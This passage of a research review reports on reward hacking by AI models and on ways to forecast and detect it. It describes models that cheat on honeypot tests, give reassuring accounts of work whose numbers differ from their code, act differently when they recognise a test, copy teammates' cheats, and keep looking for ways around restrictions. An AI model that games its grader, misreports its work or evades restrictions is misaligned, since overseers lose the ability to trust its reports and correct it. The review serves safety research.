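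If Fable 5.2 can also recognise some tests without help, the 34 percent is an average over runs in which it recognised the honeypot and runs in which it did not. Suppose that, without the sentence, it recognised the honeypot in 46 percent of runs and cheated in 7 percent of those, and that it cheated in 57 percent of the rest, as Fable 5.1 did. The overall rate would be 0.46 × 7 + 0.54 × 57, or 34 percent. Recognition could therefore account for the entire improvement from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 in this environment. This calculation shows only that the explanation is possible, and a real decline in cheating would fit the figures equally well. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know how often Fable 5.2 recognised the honeypot unaided.

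The sentence may also have worked as an instruction. A model told that a benchmark measures behaviour could reasonably infer that how it reaches the answer matters, and do the work properly for that reason, not to deceive anyone. Also testing a sentence about a benchmark that measures speed would help separate the two explanations. If cheating fell just as far, recognition of the test would be the likelier cause.

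The experiment was small, and peralice describes it as "very tentative" and a couple of days' work. Because such tests are expensive, peralice tried only one change from the earlier post, chosen as the most informative, in one environment where Fable 5.2 was known to cheat. After a reader's comment raised doubts, peralice withdrew the post's original title, which called the model "Very, Very Paranoid".

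Other observations in the post suggest that Fable 5.2's honesty is uneven. On an unfinished benchmark of honeypots, it cheated in about 10 percent of runs overall and almost never in most environments, while Opus 5.5, the next best model, cheated in about 30 percent. At first peralice thought the grader had wrongly marked some runs as cheating, because Fable 5.2's account of its work was so reassuring. On closer reading, peralice found that the numbers in that account differed materially from those in the model's code.

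As a check, peralice also gave the model an ordinary programming task from Terminal-Bench, a set of tests for command-line agents. The task was not built as a honeypot, but its scoring had known flaws. Fable 5.2 exploited them by doing an unusually large share of the work outside the timed part of the program and by tuning its solution to the test data. In peralice's opinion, the model exploits such flaws about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If so, a score based on honeypots would overstate how much the model had improved.

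Anthropic's own figures also suggest more recognition of tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In Anthropic's automated audits, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored how far the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of transcripts scored high, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

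cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this recognition changed the model's behaviour, in size or even in direction. A model might behave better because it expects a judge, or might take a shortcut because it believes that no real person will suffer. The first seems more likely in a model that has learned to follow its grader, as the later o3 checkpoints did in the experiments by Højmark and colleagues. But Anthropic's percentages fit either.

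In AISI's tests, models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, so their answers are not a reliable measure of how often they cheat. They described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway.

Rates measured on single agents may also fail to carry over to teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent also cheated, and most copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. On a new problem with no record of teammates' work, the cheating rate was 70 percent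 among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent among those that had seen an empty record.

In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. If 44 percent is roughly the chance that one agent's cheating leads another to cheat, each cheat will on average lead to more than one further cheat once an agent's work reaches three or more teammates who have not yet seen one. Cheating could then spread through much of the team, whereas with fewer such teammates it would usually die out. A team could therefore cross this threshold with no change in its members' capability, and a 2 percent rate among agents with no cheating neighbours would not show that it had.

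## Can smaller systems forecast the onset?

Pan and colleagues concluded that trends in weak agents give little warning of what stronger ones will do. Several groups have since tried to forecast hacking anyway. One aim is to predict when an exploit that a small model already uses will become dominant in a larger model. Another is to tell whether a model that looks honest now is about to start hacking. The hardest is to predict that a larger model will use a kind of exploit that no smaller model has shown. Researchers have made progress in forecasting known exploits but almost none in forecasting new ones.

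### When a known exploit will take over

Deng and colleagues built SimHack, a program that imitates a reinforcement-learning run without training a model. It takes a training recipe (a starting model, an order of problems, and settings such as the learning rate) and predicts the onset, defined as the point where reward hacking reaches half of all responses. The main experiments used 992 programming problems with Wu and Tang's test-overwriting loophole.

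SimHack does not track the model's weights. It stores three probabilities for each problem: that a response is correct, that it hacks, and that it does neither. To set the starting values, Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 responses per problem from the larger model before reinforcement learning. The program then repeats these steps until the simulated run ends:

1. Select the problems that the recipe schedules for this step.
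2. Draw imaginary responses to each problem from its current probabilities.
3. Score each response against the others for the same problem, as GRPO does.
4. Use the scores to shift the probabilities of every problem, including those outside the batch.

The sizes of the shifts come from real runs of a smaller model. SimHack gives each problem two short lists of numbers for correct answers and two for hacks. In each pair, one list describes how strongly an outcome on this problem affects other problems, and the other describes how strongly outcomes on other problems affect this one. The strength of one problem's influence on another is the dot product of the first problem's outgoing list and the second problem's incoming list. Deng and colleagues chose the numbers that best reproduced the mix of behaviours at each step of the real runs.

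Suppose a model's responses to a problem are initially 10 percent correct, 2 percent hacks and 88 percent neither, and that 16 sampled responses include one correct answer and one hack. Both earn the full reward of 3.5, and the other 14 earn 0.5 for code that compiles. The correct answer and the hack each get an advantage of √7, or about 2.6, because the reward does not distinguish them. If the resulting update raises the log odds of a hack against "neither" by 0.3 and leaves those of a correct answer unchanged, the chance of a hack on this problem rises from 2 to about 2.7 percent. The log odds of a hack on a similar problem outside the batch might rise by 0.1. Many such shifts across hundreds of problems add up until hacking dominates.

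Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, all using one recipe. They then simulated eight recipes for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, 100 times each, to get a spread of onsets for each recipe. To check the forecasts, they trained the larger model ten times with each recipe. For comparison, they also used five of those real runs to predict the other five, averaging over 100 random splits.

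| Recipe for the larger model | Error of SimHack's median onset | Error of five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random order, first seed | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second seed | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Hack-prone problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Hack-prone problems last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easy problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 responses per problem | 19.3% | 40.3% |
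| 64 responses per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

SimHack also ranked the recipes from early to late onset better than the real runs did, with a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.67.

SimHack's simulation beat real runs of the same recipe, which is surprising. One reason is that onsets vary a lot between repeated runs, so the median of five is noisy. Another is that the rival forecast uses one half of the ten runs to predict the other. If one half's average onset is later than the overall average, the other half's is earlier by the same amount, so the two halves differ by twice the distance of either from the overall average. A forecast that matched the overall average exactly would therefore have half the rival's error. This holds only roughly for medians, but SimHack's error of 11.3 is just under half the rival's 23.5, so SimHack was about as accurate as ten runs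 per recipe can show.

The zeros in the first row probably come from how Deng and colleagues define onset, not from a perfectly timed forecast. When a run never reaches 50 percent, they record its last step as the onset. If no real or simulated run at the lower learning rate reached 50 percent, every onset would be the last step and both errors would be zero. Without that row, the average errors are 12.9 and 26.9 percent.

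A developer who wants to stop a run before hacking takes over cares more about unusually early onsets than about the median. When predicting the 20th percentile, SimHack had a loss of 7.9 percent, compared with 8.3 percent for the five real runs, though the real runs did better on three of the eight recipes.

Some models that hacked more often before reinforcement learning took longer to reach a 50 percent hacking rate, so baseline frequency alone did not determine the order of onsets. This fits the account in which honest reward competes with hacking.

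Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to choose the order of training problems. They designed several orders by hand, picked the four with the latest simulated onsets, and trained the larger model on them. The real onset came 96.6 percent later on average than with four ordinary orders, and the model solved slightly more problems honestly before the onset. The comparison does not show how much of the delay came from using SimHack to choose the orders, because it leaves out the hand-made orders that the simulation ranked lower. One of the ordinary orders, with easy problems first, made hacking start earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the hard problems then come late in the run, when few honest solutions compete with the hacks.

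SimHack can simulate only runs whose problems all appeared in the smaller model's runs, because it learns separate parameters for each problem. It also needs a program that recognises the hack. In a second environment, where models could write code that passed only the example tests, Deng and colleagues refitted SimHack from scratch. They did not test whether parameters learned from one loophole would predict the takeover of another.

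The definition of a hack is also broad. A response counts as a hack if it includes a test function weaker than the official tests, even when its solution is correct. The official tests usually have dozens of cases, so an honest response with a short test function could count as a hack. SimHack may therefore predict an onset before most responses are actually cheating.

Estimating the starting probabilities requires access to the larger model and about a million sampled responses, 1,024 for each of 992 problems. An average run of the larger model lasted about 193 steps and would sample about 49,000 responses at the usual 256 per step. Deng and colleagues put the ten small runs at about 133 GPU-hours in total and one large run at about 49, so SimHack starts to save compute at the third recipe, or later if the million responses are counted. The same responses can be reused for every recipe that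 starts from the same model.

SimHack has been tested on only one jump in model size, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, which is less than sevenfold. More importantly, it learns how hacking spreads from the small model's runs, so the small model has to hack. The smallest coding model in Beigi and colleagues' experiment rarely hacked, so its runs would have contained little of the takeover seen at 7 billion parameters. SimHack can forecast when a takeover will happen if small models also undergo it, but it has not been shown to forecast one that begins only above a certain model size.

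### Whether an honest-looking model is close to onset

Ordinary testing can miss rare hacks. If 10,000 responses contain no hacks, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, and reinforcement learning can amplify an exploit that starts well below that rate. Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate the probability of rare events. A tester draws samples from a different source, in which the event is common, and then corrects for the difference between the two sources.

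Suppose that in one response out of 100,000, a model begins its reasoning by asking what the tests check, and that 40 percent of those responses end in a hack. Hacks of this kind make up 4 in a million responses, so a tester would need about 250,000 responses to see one. Now suppose a second model, trained to hack, writes the same opening one time in ten. The tester takes 100 openings from the second model and has the first model continue each one. About ten are the suspicious opening, and four of those lead to a hack. The opening is 10,000 times rarer in the first model than in the second, so the tester weights each hack by 1/10,000. The estimated rate of these hacks in the first model is 4/100 × 1/10,000, or 4 in a million, from 100 responses.

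In general, for m openings y₁ to yₘ, the estimate is

(1/m) × Σ Eᵢ × p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ),

where Eᵢ is 1 if the continuation hacks and 0 if it does not, p is the opening's probability under the model being tested, and q is its probability under the source of the openings.

EleutherAI tried this on GPT-OSS-20B, saving copies of the model as supervised fine-tuning taught it to exploit faulty coding tests. To get openings, the group fine-tuned another copy on exploits without the reasoning, then let it reason before answering. This fine-tuning had not directly changed how the copy reasons, so its openings were fairly natural for the original model and still often led to exploits. The group also measured the hack rate directly, with up to 64 responses per problem.

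| Saved copy | Measured hack rate | Estimate from importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.0000003% |
| 6 | 0.3% | 0.005% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0.000005% |
| 25 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| 76 | 35% | 140% |
| 100 | 44% | 110% |
| 228 | 61% | 110% |

At the first three copies, when hacking was rare and a forecast would have been most useful, the estimates were about 60 to 100,000 times too low. Between copies 6 and 15, the estimate fell a thousandfold while the real rate rose. The final estimates exceeded 100 percent, which is impossible for a probability. The formula gives a few openings very large weights, so one or two lucky continuations can dominate the sum.

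EleutherAI traced the early errors to how the first hacks arose. The openings contained reasoning about cheating, but most early hacks did not. Words such as "cheat" or "bypass" were absent from the reasoning in three of the four hacks at copy 6, about 63 percent of 56 hacks at copy 15, and 17 percent of 192 at copy 44. The early hacks seemed to arise by accident from ordinary reasoning. In the example above, if ordinary openings also produced an accidental hack 3 times in 10,000, the true rate would be about 75 times the estimate.

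The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. EleutherAI measured how fast the estimate for each kind of exploit grew over the first few copies to predict whether the model would later use that exploit in more than 10 percent of responses. The predictions were scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 50 percent. The trend scored 90 percent with copies up to about step 5 and 100 percent with copies up to about step 14. With openings written by Claude, a model from another developer, the score at the later point was only 52 percent.

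The perfect score came from an easy test. The test had six positive cases and ten negative ones, but eight of the negatives came from models trained on unrelated data, which were not expected to start hacking. Only 12 of the 60 positive-negative pairs therefore compared two exploits within the model that was learning to hack. The training was also supervised, so the test does not cover the slow discovery and amplification of exploits that happen in reinforcement learning. The probe score of Beigi and colleagues is better evidence because it preceded sustained hacking by about 40 steps in a real reinforcement-learning run, though that run had only three known exploits.

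Importance sampling has worked better on harmful requests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made a less safe copy of a model by shifting its internal activations away from refusal, then sampled from that copy. On 313 harmful requests, their estimates from 1,000 samples generally agreed with direct estimates from 10,000. With 500 samples, they could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Whether a model refuses usually depends on the first few words of its reply, so a copy that refuses less often probably covers the main way a model comes to give a harmful answer. Hacks can come from many kinds of reasoning, including innocent ones, so a single source of samples covers them less well.

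In the same experiments, the probability of a rare behaviour depended heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues used 25 rewordings of each request, all with roughly the same meaning. For one request, the probability that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, would answer harmfully rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 under the most effective rewording. If exploits are as sensitive to wording, a baseline frequency measured on one set of coding problems may be badly wrong for another set, even with the same model and loophole.

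Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how the worst case grows as one model answers more queries. For each test query, they computed the probability that the model would show some bad behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They converted each probability p to the score −ln(−ln p) and fitted a line to the ten highest scores. Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries.

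For example, write each probability as 10 to the power −k. Suppose that the most dangerous query in 100 has k = 4, a probability of 1 in 10,000, and that the most dangerous in 1,000 has k = 3. The straight line implies that k shrinks by the same factor, 0.75, for every tenfold increase in queries. The most dangerous query in 10,000 would then have k = 2.25, a probability of about 0.6 percent, and the most dangerous in 100,000 would have k = 1.69, or about 2 percent. A test of 1,000 queries would therefore have predicted this 2 percent probability even though the behaviour almost never occurred in the test.

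Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. They report that the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time, with an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 percent missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve.

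Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the forecast was right 75 percent of the time about whether any query would produce the behaviour in more than half of responses.

For reward hacking, the method could estimate whether a training run will sample a rare exploit at all, which reinforcement learning could then amplify. It could not predict when the exploit would take over, because the line describes a fixed model and training changes the model at every step. Jones and colleagues also assumed that the later queries resemble the test queries. They did not compare small models with large ones, or a model before and after training.

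### Whether a new kind of exploit will appear

All these methods need a definition of the behaviour in advance, but Polynomaly, a detection benchmark proposed by Pan and colleagues, does not. The detector receives a small trusted policy and must label other policies as acceptable or problematic without seeing the true reward. The benchmark has 74 policies from five of the traffic and COVID tasks, 38 of them problematic.

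The detectors measure how differently two policies act. They run the unknown policy, stop at regular intervals, and compare its probabilities for each possible action with the probabilities that the trusted policy would give in the same situation. One measure is the Hellinger distance, which Pan and colleagues define as

½ × Σ (√P(a) − √Q(a))²,

where P(a) and Q(a) are the probabilities that the two policies give to action a, with an integral in place of the sum for continuous actions such as acceleration. It is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that never choose the same action. Suppose that, on some day of the epidemic, the trusted policy would tighten the rules with probability 0.1, keep them with probability 0.8 and loosen them with probability 0.1, while the unknown policy's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The distance is about 0.17.

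The other measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares each policy with the average of the two. The detectors then take either the mean of the distances over a run or their range, the gap between the largest and smallest. The table lists the detectors' AUROC scores.

| Task and fault in the proxy | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, misweighted | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
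| Ramp, speed measured only near the merge | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Ramp, average speed replaces commute time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Narrowing road, misweighted | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, no penalty for political cost | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task, and none was best on all five, so someone with a new environment and no labels would not know which one to trust. The samples are also small. The COVID task has six problematic and seven acceptable policies, which make 42 pairs, so 45.2 percent means 19 pairs in the right order and 88.1 percent means 37. Random guessing would have a standard error of about 17 percentage points on this task, so 45.2 percent is indistinguishable from guessing.

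A plausible explanation for the COVID result is that a policy that brings in strict rules early differs from the trusted policy on a few important days but may agree with it on most others. Averaging over a 200-day run hides these differences, while the range captures them. But when the range is used, a harmless policy that makes one odd choice also gets a high score.

A more basic problem is that distance from the trusted policy doesn't measure harm. The trusted policy is acceptable but not the best available, so a policy that does the job better will also act differently. The trusted policy's outputs may also be uninformative in situations it never reaches by itself, such as when a car is stopped on a ramp.

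Policies that act almost alike can also produce very different results. Laidlaw and colleagues found that in the glucose environment, policies that gave similar insulin doses at each moment led to very different blood sugar levels, presumably because small differences add up. They also found that penalizing the agent during training for reaching different situations than a base policy prevented hacking more reliably than penalizing it for choosing different actions. A detector that compared situations might do better on Polynomaly, although they did not test one there.

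A Polynomaly detector could flag an exploit nobody had thought of, but only after someone has trained the larger policy. It can therefore shorten the time between the onset of hacking and its discovery, but it cannot predict from small policies alone that the larger one will hack.

OpenAI's method for finding misbehaviour before release also requires running the new model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and searched the replies for misbehaviour. They tested this on models that OpenAI had already released. One of these, GPT-5.1, had introduced a new kind of reward hack they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. Their method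 would have found this hack before release, but it could not have revealed it from the earlier model's replies.

Predicting how common a known hack would be in the next model was also difficult. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold.

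They also tried the simplest forecast, that each kind of misbehaviour will stay as common as it was in the previous model. Across 20 kinds, the simulation beat this forecast on 11 and lost on nine, mainly because many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least half, the simulation won on eight. The previous model's rate is therefore a good forecast while rates stay stable, but it cannot predict the onset of a hack that the previous model never used.

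Even a search of the new model would usually miss very rare hacks. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. The search may also miss hacks that depend on new abilities, because conversations with an older model may never give the new one a reason to use them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work for long periods that kept looking for ways around restrictions where earlier models had given up. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behavior.

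No forecast based only on the behaviour of smaller models can reliably predict the onset of reward hacking. Two training environments could be identical except that one contains a loophole only larger models can exploit. Small models would never trigger it, so their runs would look the same in both environments. Any forecast based on those runs would be the same for both environments and wrong about one of them.

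This problem affects the methods above in different ways. SimHack replaces a starting probability of zero with a small positive number that the researchers chose, so its forecast for an exploit that never appeared in the 1,024 responses to any problem would depend on that choice. EleutherAI's method needs worked examples of the exploit to train the source of its openings, and Jones and colleagues need a rule for deciding whether an answer shows the behaviour. Beigi and colleagues' probe needs a set of solutions that already contain hacks.

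Extra information can distinguish the two environments. A researcher who suspects a particular loophole can measure how well small models perform each step of the exploit, or write the exploit by hand and check how much reward it earns. Either would help predict when a larger model will be able to use the loophole. But both methods require someone to suspect the loophole first, so they can't forecast exploits that no one has anticipated.
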